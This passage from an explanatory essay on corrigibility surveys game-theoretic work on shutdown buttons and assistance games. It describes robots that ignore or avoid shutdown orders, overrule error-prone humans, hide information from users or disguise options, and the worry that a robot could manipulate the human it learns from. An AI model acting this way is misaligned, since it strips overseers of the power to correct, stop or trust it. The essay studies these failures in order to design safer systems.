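Carey then let the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has chosen the risky action but before it does any damage. The faulty robot continues anyway, because it expects a reward of either 2 or 54 from doing so, and under its reward function no sensible person would ask it to stop. It can only conclude that she gave the order by mistake, even though Carey's robots assume people make such mistakes less than 1% of the time.

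Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order solves this as long as someone can give the order. The human can always order the safe action first, then order a shutdown if the robot goes ahead with the risky one. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot knows about the hard-coding, and if it finds a route on which nobody can give the order, it takes that route and again causes the loss of 50.

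Carey tried two patches. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes a working robot shut itself down too, so the human gets nothing from a working robot or a faulty one. The second is a version of Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference", which gives the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but the robot will avoid the button if doing so brings a small gain, perhaps because it can put the button's hardware to another use.

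The games match four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a "corrigible" system, one that accepts correction. Such a system should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, have no incentive to stop people from pressing it, have no incentive to press the button itself, and build other agents only if they also obey shutdown orders.

| Game | Faulty robot when $\theta=1$ | Value to the human | Condition broken |
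|---|---|---|---|
| Button, with obedience left to the robot | Ignores the order | Negative | Shut down on request |
| Hard-coded obedience | Shuts down | 0.9 | None |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the button | Avoids it | Negative | No prevention; obedient sub-agents |
| The same, with a large reward for shutdown | Shuts down, as does the working robot | 0 | No pressing its own button |
| The same, with compensation; avoidance costs a little | Shuts down | Positive | None |
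| The same, with compensation; avoidance pays a little | Avoids the button | Negative | No prevention; obedient sub-agents |

Avoiding the shutdown button can represent a more drastic act, such as creating a sub-agent. A robot that removes the part of itself that carries out shutdown orders has in effect built a successor without a button.

Carey chose the numbers to make the point. If the sign error had probability $p$ instead of 10%, the best value without a button would be $1.5-25.5p$, which is positive for any $p$ below about 6%. So the games don't show how often an assistance game would turn out badly in practice. Whatever the numbers, though, the learned reason to obey disappears in exactly the case for which people want a button. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the action's value are right.

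### The price of obedience, and of a missing feature

One answer to Carey would be to make the robot obey every order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, who devised the model that Carey adapted, worked out what this would cost. They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows the human's order $o_n$ in round $n$, and the autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns by using its own judgement:

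$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_n, \pi^R(h)) - R(s_n, o_n)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the history of states and orders so far. The two terms are equal whenever the robot obeys, so it can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. If its model is correct, the best robot acts on its posterior mean of $\theta$. Such a robot never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one, and is itself blindly obedient only if the human never errs. As it learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are best. The more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains by overruling her, although it learns more slowly from her noisier orders.

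Milli and colleagues then ran simulations in which the robot's model was wrong. In each round, a simulated human ordered the robot to take one of ten actions. The human was noisily rational, meaning that she was more likely to order actions with higher rewards but didn't always order the best one. Each action's reward was the sum of its ten randomly drawn features, weighted by $\theta$. The robot ignored any prior and estimated $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, picking the weights that made her orders so far most probable. With this method, misjudging how noisy she is changes the scale of the robot's estimate of $\theta$ but not its choice of action.

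A robot whose reward model lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed more often than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning it would have done better to follow every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct features, and it still reached the maximum advantage in the long run.

A robot that compares ten routes by speed alone will judge either the fastest or the slowest to be best, whatever weight it puts on speed. If its owner orders one of the other eight because the road is quiet, no value of $\theta$ in the robot's model makes that route the best, so it will never carry out the order. With more features, the robot has more ways to explain her orders. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model that is too complex.

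They also use this effect to detect missing features. With the right features, a robot that estimates $\theta$ by maximum likelihood will obey almost any first order, because some value of $\theta$ can usually explain a single order. The robot starts with a "burn-in" period in which it obeys everything. After each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its only evidence. If it would have chosen differently too often, it concludes that its features are incomplete and keeps obeying permanently. With a burn-in of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when none were.

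Carey objects that the test depends on how the robot classifies actions. Suppose the human keeps choosing a good action over a bad one, but the robot treats the two as the same action and always performs the bad version. It predicts her choices perfectly, so it passes the test, but it does the wrong thing forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can ignore every shutdown order while recording complete agreement with her.

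Nobody has shown that this confusion is likely, and a test that catches missing features is useful even if it catches nothing else. But the test can only detect errors that make the human's orders look surprising. The simulations also limit the damage from a mistake, because each round is independent of the last. A robot that wrongly disobeys loses some reward in that round only, whereas Carey's robot loses 50 before anyone can find out what is wrong with it.

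### How a robot can learn the opposite of the truth

The robot can learn the wrong reward even when its prior includes the true one. A person's choice is evidence of what she wants only relative to the options she was choosing among, and the robot has to guess what those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

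Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether a shopper cares about value or packaging, and expects her to buy the packet she prefers nine times out of ten. If she buys the better-packaged one once, the robot becomes 90% confident that she cares about packaging. After five such purchases, the odds are $9^5$, or about 59,000 to 1. If the robot had known that she only ever saw that packet, it would have stayed at even odds, because buying the only packet available doesn't show which one she prefers.

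Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind in four small grids containing patches of lava and a goal square. A simulated human chose the best path from a limited set, and the robot inferred her reward function while assuming she had chosen from a different set. They ran 24 trials for each type of error and compared the robot's performance with how it would have performed knowing her real options. The median loss was zero for every type, so the error often made no difference to what the robot did.

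The averages varied much more. The mean loss was 0.228 when the robot's assumed set contained all of the human's paths plus a better one that she didn't have. When the sets overlapped but each contained paths the other lacked, and only the robot's set contained the best path, the mean loss was 2.059 and the worst case was 24.7.

In the worst cases, the human had only bad paths to choose from and took the least bad one, but every alternative the robot thought she had was better. Because she seemed to have rejected shorter paths with less lava, the robot concluded that she wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible. It had calculated correctly from a false assumption about her options, so better evidence of the same kind would have made it more certain of the wrong conclusion.

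Errors can also cancel out. If the human would pick the same path from either set, and each set is as likely to be hers as the robot's, the expected loss is exactly zero, because swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes the disastrous overlap less likely. Their advice is sensible because it reduces the damage on average, but some damage remains. The peanut robot had already assumed too large a set, and so had the robot in another of their experiments. There, the human considered only paths that ended at the goal because she took "goal" to mean the end. The robot assumed that she had considered stopping elsewhere, and its loss was 0.666.

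### Fully updated deference

A robot with a wrong model is most dangerous once it has finished learning, because its reason to defer shrinks along with its uncertainty. This is harmless only if it has learned correctly. Suppose the action in the off-switch example, worth either +10 or −20, is actually worth −20, but the robot gives that case a probability of only 0.1%. The robot then expects letting the human decide to be worth just 0.02 more than acting at once. If waiting for her decision reduced the value by 0.03, the robot would act without waiting, even though she would have objected and avoided a loss of 20.

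Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. They add that even before the robot has finished learning, it has a reason to resist shutdown, keep observing and act later if it can foresee getting the remaining information without being switched off. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to learn the colour from people, but nothing it learns will change its goal of making paperclips, and it has no further use for people once it knows the colour.

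In the post, Stuart Russell, who leads Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), replies to MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously and ask permission while it learned. Russell adds that if the prior left out the true reward function but included one that was only 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the best possible result, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

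Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops exploring when more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, even if it is still uncertain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would by then have led it to values far from human ones. He grants that a rule for learning preferences may be much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argues that if the rule is wrong, the fact that it was meant to learn from people gives the AI no reason to let them fix it.

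Russell also points out that "keep observing" is an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the robot should announce it and let the human object. This works when the robot's model allows an objection to count as evidence that observing is harmful. The paperclip AI expects people to object for reasons unrelated to colour.

The post's central question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Carey's game raises a difficulty here for Russell's 0.1% error. Russell measures the error by how much value people lose, so a small error is harmless by definition. Designers can't measure it that way without knowing the true reward function. They can see the code, but in Carey's game a one-character error in the code turns a loss of 50 into a gain of 54. However, Yudkowsky doesn't prove that every learning rule anyone can state would end in disaster, and people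 provide a great deal of evidence that they don't want to be killed for paperclips. The problem of fully updated deference is therefore best understood as a consequence of misspecification, and it shows that uncertainty gives no separate protection once the learning has gone wrong.

### How much has to be right?

Defenders can fairly say that any safety method fails if it is built wrongly, just as a shutdown button fails if its wire is broken. Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work, but disagrees about how much. The off-switch theorem applies only if the prior, the reward function and the robot's way of classifying actions are all free of serious errors, yet a shutdown button is supposed to be the last resort when one of them isn't. He would prefer a small module, simple enough for people to verify, that detects shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. Even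 if the rest of the system is badly wrong, the robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system could feasibly be described within the CIRL framework, but his own attempts, which used rewards for shutting down, did not get the incentives right.

A richer set of hypotheses would do more to restore learned deference than Carey's games suggest. Suppose the faulty robot assigns a 1% probability to its plus sign being wrong and the correct sign being a minus, and assumes that the human gives the wrong one of two orders 0.5% of the time. The human orders the safe action because $\theta=1$. This order is correct if the sign should be a minus and $\theta=1$, and a mistake under every other hypothesis. The robot's probability for that combination therefore rises from 0.5% to 50%, the expected value of the risky action falls to about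 −11, and the robot obeys.

A programmer who thought of doubting the sign would probably have checked it. It is harder to include doubts about mistakes that nobody has thought of, and Carey notes that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. Milli and colleagues got their encouraging result by adding features to a list that already contained all the true ones, so it supports using a broad model but doesn't help a designer judge when the model is broad enough.

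A third reply is to stop relying on uncertainty for deference. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward function with five separate terms. In order of priority, they reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, and the weights have to satisfy conditions such as

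$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

where $B$ is the largest size that the task reward can have. Waiting scores +1 on the first term, while acting at once or switching itself off scores −1. The condition guarantees that nothing the agent could gain on truthfulness, impact or the task by not waiting would make up for the difference.

Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy is to wait for approval, whatever the agent believes about human preferences and however irrational the human is. In Carey's game, a sign error in the task term would still make the agent expect 54 from the risky action, but if its designers had set $B$ at 54 or more, it would ask first and the human could refuse. Other recent designs also avoid relying on doubt about the reward. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models oversight without trying to learn the human's reward function, and *Corrigibility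 Transformation* (2025) gives a method for making an agent with any goal accept shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* combines the two approaches. It gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, but also proves that a robot must represent its uncertainty to remain under the supervision of a human with limited rationality.

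Nayebi's design still needs some things to be right, but fewer. When the agent has to learn the five terms, the probability of a safety failure in one round is at most a constant times the error, which includes the largest gap between the learned and true totals in any situation. If the sign error were in the deference term, this gap would push the bound above 1, where it guarantees nothing. Still, checking whether an agent waited for permission is much easier than checking whether it understood what someone wants, so the design makes progress on Carey's complaint.

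The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than it first appears. Its proof requires each of three safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. One of the margins is smaller than $\alpha_4$, which is less than a quarter of $B_{\max}$, so the requirement can hold only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/9, meaning that the agent values the next round less than a ninth as much as the present one. Even then, the bound on the probability of failure over ten rounds includes a factor of more than 400 million. The paper's further result that the human benefits overall applies only if the lowest expected task reward in any safe round is at least $B$. Since $B$ is also the maximum task reward, every safe round would have to achieve the maximum expected reward, and the formula then allows no error.

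Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one an attacker has modified, will ever break the rules. It is feasible, however, to check whether an agent breaks them within a limited number of steps.

Built-in deference also brings back the problem that Milli and colleagues identified, since an agent that always waits for approval gives up whatever it could have gained by overruling a mistaken human. Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility in a single round and still leave people worse off. Even in the single-round case, he has to assume that the human is vigilant to prove a benefit, meaning that she switches the agent off whenever the information she has indicates that its action would be worse than shutdown.

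## What happens when the human makes mistakes or sees less than the robot?

A robot with a sound prior and the right reward function can still have good reason to override a person's decision. She may misjudge what is good for her, or the robot may know something she doesn't. The off-switch theorem excludes both possibilities by assuming that the human knows the value of the action and always decides accordingly.

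### A human who errs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relaxed this assumption in the same paper. In their example of the car and the toddler, the car is almost certain that it should drive safely to preschool, and the child is almost certain to misuse a switch. For less extreme cases they assume a noisily rational human, who lets an action worth $U$ to her go ahead with probability

$$\pi^H(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta U}}$$

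As before, a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable human. (Their own $\beta$ is the inverse of this one, so in their paper zero stands for perfect rationality.)

Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth $0.95\times10-0.05\times20=8.5$. Deferring to a human who never errs would be worth 9.5. But if she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, deferring is worth

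$$0.95\times0.8\times10-0.05\times0.2\times20=7.4$$

and the robot acts without asking. Her wrong vetoes cost 1.9 on average, while her correct ones save only 0.8. The robot would defer to her only if her error rate were below about 9.5%.

Letting her errors depend on the stakes changes little. A noisily rational human who wrongly vetoes the +10 action 20% of the time lets the −20 action through only about 6% of the time, which raises the value of deferring to 7.54. The robot's confidence matters much more. Suppose it gave the two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, as in the earlier off-switch example. Deferring to the person with the fixed 20% error rate would then be worth 3.2, compared with −2 for acting and 0 for switching off, so the robot would defer to the same person it had bypassed before.

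The kind of mistake matters too. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the robot to have any belief about $U$ and the human to have different error rates for good and bad actions. The formula in their main theorem swaps two probabilities, but the proof has them the right way round, and it follows that the robot prefers acting to asking when

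$$P(U\ge0)\;v\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid U\ge0] \;>\; P(U<0)\;c\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]$$

where $v$ is the probability that she vetoes a good action and $c$ the probability that she catches a bad one. In the example with 95% confidence, consulting someone who approves everything is worth 8.5, the same as acting, so the robot loses nothing by asking her. Consulting someone who catches every bad action but also vetoes a fifth of the good ones is worth 7.6, so the robot bypasses her. A nervous supervisor therefore loses her say before a careless one does, even though she offers far more protection if the robot has misjudged the odds.

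### How much doubt does a robot need?

When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that its incentive to defer has two parts:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $C$ is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the value gained because her overrides are not random. It depends on how much more readily she approves an action as its value rises, multiplied by the variance of the robot's belief about that value. The second term is the value her overrides would lose if they were random. When the robot is nearly certain, the first term is almost zero, so the robot has little reason to wait for even a fairly sensible human.

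Designers can make the robot defer more by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version where the robot receives a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences. The robot was most useful when the variance of its belief matched the correct Bayesian variance. Extra uncertainty reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

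*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the robot learns about the human's tastes. She first sends it a list of comparisons, such as which of two risottos she prefers. The robot works out a probability distribution over her tastes, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, do nothing and leave her with her usual one, or let her choose. Her comparisons contain random noise, so when she likes two recipes almost equally, she sometimes picks the one she likes slightly less.

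They prove that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to such a person, even when it is wrong. But uncertainty alone isn't enough to make a robot defer. Suppose the robot expects the new recipe to be better by 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in her comparison also has a standard deviation of 1. Letting her choose is then worth 0.98, slightly less than the 1 it expects from cooking the new recipe, so it cooks without asking. If the robot's standard deviation were 2, letting her choose would be worth 1.32, and it would ask.

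Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never deferred, as the theorem predicts. Benavoli and colleagues treat an ordinary neural network as this kind of robot, because it outputs an estimate without a measure of its uncertainty. Robots that used one of three approximations of the full distribution sometimes deferred, and all three approximations led to similar decisions, which suggests that even a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none for deciding when to defer.

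Their follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describes how a sensible person can look irrational. People who compare chatbot answers for training usually have to pick one, even if they find the two incomparable, and they may pick the other if they see the same pair again. A robot that interprets these reversals as mistakes has less reason to defer to people, so the paper proposes letting them answer that they can't choose.

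### Longer jobs and costly questions

The off-switch game lasts one round, and asking costs nothing. An assistant that works for someone over a longer period faces different incentives.

Suppose a gardening robot has 30 days of work ahead. On the first morning it proposes pruning the roses, and its owner tells it to switch off. In the one-round game, the robot could do no better than obey. Over 30 days, there may be another job that she would welcome. If mowing is worth 1 a day, switching off could forfeit 29, so the robot accepts her judgement about the roses but ignores her order. It stays on but idle until the next morning, then proposes mowing.

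Giving her a third answer, "wait", solves the problem. She would choose it if any other job were worth doing, so when she says "switch off" instead, the robot can infer that it has nothing to gain by staying on. But this works only if she answers correctly, which becomes harder as plans get longer. Most people can judge whether to cut a particular branch more reliably than they can judge a month's schedule with contingencies for the weather. She could insist on approving each step, but then the number of questions would grow with the length of the job.

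Each question also takes up her time, and in Neth's hotel example a small penalty for asking was enough to stop a confident robot from doing so. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when messages carry a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

Some of this is good service, since few people want an assistant that asks permission to open every drawer. The disobedience is also fairly mild, because the gardening robot stays on against orders but doesn't prune the roses after its owner has objected.

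### A human who is still learning what she wants

In a standard assistance game, the human knows $\theta$ from the start. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) keep her preferences fixed but let her discover them by experience, like someone trying different ways to organise a desk. Their model is based on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide pulls between testing the machines and playing the one that looks best. In the assistive version, the human requests a machine, and the robot pulls either that machine or another. The human sees the payout, but the robot sees only her requests.

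If the human already knew which machine was best and only occasionally requested the wrong one, the robot could pull the machine she had requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's expected total loss would then stay finite however long the game lasted.

The same rule can fail permanently when she is still learning. Suppose she enjoys half of her visits to her usual café and would enjoy four out of five visits to a new one. If her first visits to the new café disappoint her, and she always asks for the place with the better record so far, she will go back to the old one. The robot counts her requests, concludes that she prefers the old café, and keeps taking her there. She gets no further evidence about the new café, so her requests never change. Chan and colleagues prove that a pair like this gets stuck with positive probability, so their average loss doesn't shrink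 to zero.

A robot that knows she is learning can avoid this trap. It occasionally takes her to each café regardless of her requests, doing so less often over time, and otherwise follows her most frequent request. As long as she most often requests the café that has pleased her most on average, they eventually settle on the best one.

Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to assist simulated humans over 50 rounds with four machines. Some robots had the correct model of how the human learned, while another assumed she already knew her preferences but occasionally made mistakes. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

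| How the human learns | Correct model | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best machine so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each machine in proportion to its chance of being best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that could plausibly be very good (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
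| Follows a near-optimal rule (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The wrong assumption made the robot's help worse than no help in four of the five cases. In a separate test with three of the five strategies, a robot with this assumption estimated the true payouts less accurately after observing five of the human's choices than before observing any. The small loss with the correct model in the last row comes from imperfect training, since the robot could have matched the human's unaided performance by following every request.

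The best learner is not always the easiest to help. Someone who switches machines after every loss does badly alone, because she will abandon even the best one. But the robot can tell from her next request exactly what the last payout was. When the robot had the correct model of her behavior, the pair fell short of always playing the best machine by a total of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner.

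In another version, the robot decided in each round whether to choose a machine itself or let the human choose. After training, it first tried the machines on her behalf so that she could learn about them, then watched which ones she chose. Once it had learned what she preferred, it took over for the remaining rounds. This strategy was in her interest because her preferences were fixed and the robot's model of how she learned was correct. The experiments had no human participants, and nobody knows which of these strategies, if any, real people follow.

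A robot can also misread someone who knows what she wants. In the block-stacking game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a robot that interprets the person's moves as if she were working alone may complete the wrong shape no matter what she does. They call this robot incorrigible in the short term. It never refuses an order, but she has no move that it would interpret as a correction.

The paper's solution is for the robot to expect the human to choose moves for their effect on its beliefs, but this requires her to be very reliable. Suppose each correct block earns a point, each wrong one loses a point, and the robot initially gives the true shape a 10% chance. Suppose also that the robot assumes she is planning for a partner whose own choices are noisily rational with $\beta=1$. According to the paper's formulas, her move changes the robot's mind only if her own $\beta$ is above about 10.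 A human with $\beta=10$, choosing between two options one point apart, would pick the worse one about once in 22,000 tries. The reliability required of her grows exponentially if she plans for a partner who responds more sharply to small differences in value.

### A human who sees less than the robot

An AI assistant may read thousands of files before proposing a change that its user sees only as a one-line summary. Garber, Subramani and colleagues study this imbalance in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the human and the robot each have private observations. Although the human is perfectly rational, asking her carries no penalty, and both players have the same goal, the optimal robot still sometimes acts without asking.

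In their main example, a user wants to delete some files and the robot writes code to do it. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether its code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
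| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human can't tell which code it has written. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approves on version 2.0, where it is +2, so the expected payoff is 1. They do better if the robot runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any code it asks about is modern, so she can approve it on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0. This raises the expected payoff to 1.75. But in a quarter of cases the robot runs legacy code on version 2.0, where the payoff is −1. She would have prevented this if she had known what the robot was about to do.

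Giving the human more information seems like an obvious way to increase deference. A second example shows that it can do the opposite. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the robot always asks, she refuses whenever the digit is 1 and approves when it is 2. If she can see the full number, the best robot runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. The expected values are as follows:

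| What the user sees | Robot always asks | Robot runs A and asks about B |
|---|---|---|
| First digit only | 1 | 5/6 |
| Full version number | 7/6 | 4/3 |

If the robot asks only when it has code B, the human can tell which code it has by whether it asks. She can use this well only if she can also tell version 1.0, where code B is disastrous, from version 1.1, where it works. If she can, it is better for the robot to ask only about code B, even though it then runs code A on version 1.1 and she loses 2.

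Garber and colleagues also find that the robot may defer less when it has less information, or when it can send the human more kinds of message. These effects don't require her to infer anything from the robot's questions. In the example with three versions, the same policies are best even if she decides from the version number alone.

The robot can always defer without loss if it has no relevant information that the human lacks, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. If she can tell the robot everything she has observed, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, more information or communication does not always lead to more deference, although neither can lower the expected payoff as long as both players use the best pair of policies.

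Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that bypasses someone only when this maximizes her payoff is still a concern, because the model's payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. If she also values being asked, or if the payoff function omits a serious harm, the policy with the highest score may not be the one she would choose. Garber and colleagues leave open how often examples like theirs arise outside the model.

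### When the robot hides information

A human who ignores what the robot's behaviour implies can do worse when she receives more information, so the robot may show her less. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, examine when a perfectly aligned assistant would do this. They count an action as interference if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the human a more informative view. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, even though interference makes her less certain.

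Often the best assistant reveals more than it has to. In one example, it installs CUDA, software for running computations on graphics cards, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without an error log, the user's best choice is not to run the experiment, which is worth 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, for an expected value of 0.5. The best assistant therefore exposes its own failures. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on human approval can instead reward a system for hiding error messages.

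Emmons and colleagues identify three separate reasons for interference. One is that the assistant has information it cannot communicate. For example, a user may be looking at a list of CUDA versions when only the assistant has information about which ones work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason disappears if the assistant has no private information or has an unlimited channel to the human. Even without such a channel, removing the versions counts as interference only when each action is judged in isolation. If the user knows the assistant's rule for removing versions, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference when it is judged with the assistant's policy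 known to the human.

Another reason is to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user choosing a machine for a computing job cares a lot about whether it is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about who made the processor. Only ordinary machines are available now, so her choice would reveal only the weaker preference. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine and learn the stronger preference, which it needs for a later job. This incentive disappears if the two can communicate freely in both directions. It would also disappear if they had agreed that choosing the first machine meant "I prefer graphics processors", but Emmons and colleagues consider such an agreement implausible. If the assistant just asked instead, they point out, constant questions would be a burden when it has many decisions to make.

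The last reason is human error. Suppose a user has to choose between two options for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which shows only which option is better. If she is noisily rational with $\beta=1$, her expected value is about 3.86 with the manual and about 3.93 with the summary.

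The summary helps because it hides from her that some choices hardly matter. With the manual, she knows when only 1 is at stake and picks the better option just 73% of the time, whereas with the summary she always expects the better option to be worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time. Neither player has any private information in this example, so better communication would not remove the incentive to interfere. Emmons and colleagues explain the effect intuitively by saying that the manual is more complicated and so easier to misread, but the calculation does not include length. They prove that for any finite $\beta$ there is some game in which the best assistant interferes because of this effect.

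They also simulated a shopping game with five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human saw the first number for every product, and the robot saw the second number for some of them. The robot could hide products before she chose, which passed on some of what it knew but wasted what she knew about the hidden ones. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the robot had seen two of its numbers and she chose almost at random, it did best to hide four products, in effect choosing for her. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products did more harm than good. When her reliability was held fixed, a robot that had seen none of its numbers did best to hide nothing, and one that had seen more of them had reason to hide more.

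### Disobedience or manipulation?

A robot that acts without asking, like the one that expects 8.5 from acting and 7.4 from deferring, is disobedient at worst. It can get a better result by leaving the human out, so it doesn't try to change what she says, sees or wants. The same is true of the robot that runs legacy code unasked and of the gardener that ignores an order to switch off. The block-stacking robot is trying to do what the human wants but misunderstands her, so it isn't even disobedient.

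The robot in the bandit game is harder to classify because it overrides the human's requests and also decides which experiences she learns from. If it did this to make her ask for something that suited the robot, it would be manipulating her. But in the model, it gains only if her requests become a better guide to what she likes. Its influence is therefore closer to teaching, although she has not agreed to it.

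All three kinds of interference change what the human sees, but they are not equally troubling. A user who knows the rule is better informed when the assistant removes incompatible versions from a list. The short summary is accurate, though she might object if she learned that the assistant had withheld the stakes to keep her careful. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when interference occurs and let them override it.

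Disguising the machine is manipulation in the ordinary sense, because the assistant shows the user something false to get a revealing answer. The case against manipulation doesn't rule this out, since it depends on the fact that a corrupted answer is never worth more than an honest one. Here the user honestly answers a falsified question, and her choice reveals more about $\theta$ than it would have if she had seen the real machines.

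## What if the robot can steer the answers it learns from?

An assistant that disguises a machine changes what the user sees, but her answer still reflects her own preferences. Pressure, propaganda or drugs, however, can change how she behaves afterwards, including what she says she wants. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this possibility central to his criticism of CIRL. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), he argued that a robot that can predict and manipulate people could make the human confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

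This seems to contradict the argument that a corrupted answer is never worth more than an honest one, but that argument holds only if the robot can tell which answers are corrupt. CIRL describes the human as someone who knows her reward function and perhaps makes random mistakes, and Armstrong thinks this description gives the robot too little information to tell.

### A first move that changes the human

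His later post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* makes the worry precise with a small game. In the opening state, neither player can earn any reward or affect the next state. In an ordinary CIRL game, the robot's first action would then be irrelevant, because the robot also has no private information to pass on.

Now suppose that one of the robot's possible first actions is manipulative, such as tricking the human, drugging her or operating on her brain. If the robot takes it, she will act from then on like someone with the reward parameter $\theta'$. Otherwise she will act on her true parameter, $\theta$. Let $I$ equal 1 if the robot manipulates her and 0 if it doesn't. Her policy is then

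$$\pi^H = I\,\pi_{\theta'} + (1-I)\,\pi_{\theta}$$

CIRL allows this policy, because the human can respond to anything the robot has done. But in general no ordinary reward parameter explains it. A CIRL reward depends only on the present state and actions, whereas this human behaves differently in the same state depending on what the robot did at the start. Some later models can't represent her. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, assume for simplicity that the human's action depends only on the present state and $\theta$, so an early push could affect her later behaviour only if the state recorded it.

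Suppose the robot doesn't know $\theta$ or $\theta'$ but can predict that she will behave in one of these two ways. It can treat her behaviour after the push as a kind of error, or it can treat all of her behaviour as expressing what she wants.

### Telling a preference from a bias

To treat the human as partly irrational, the robot has to split her policy $\pi^H$ into a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, a rule that turns what she wants into what she does, so that $p(R)=\pi^H$. The natural split here would treat $R_\theta$ as the reward and her susceptibility to drugs or propaganda as part of the planner.

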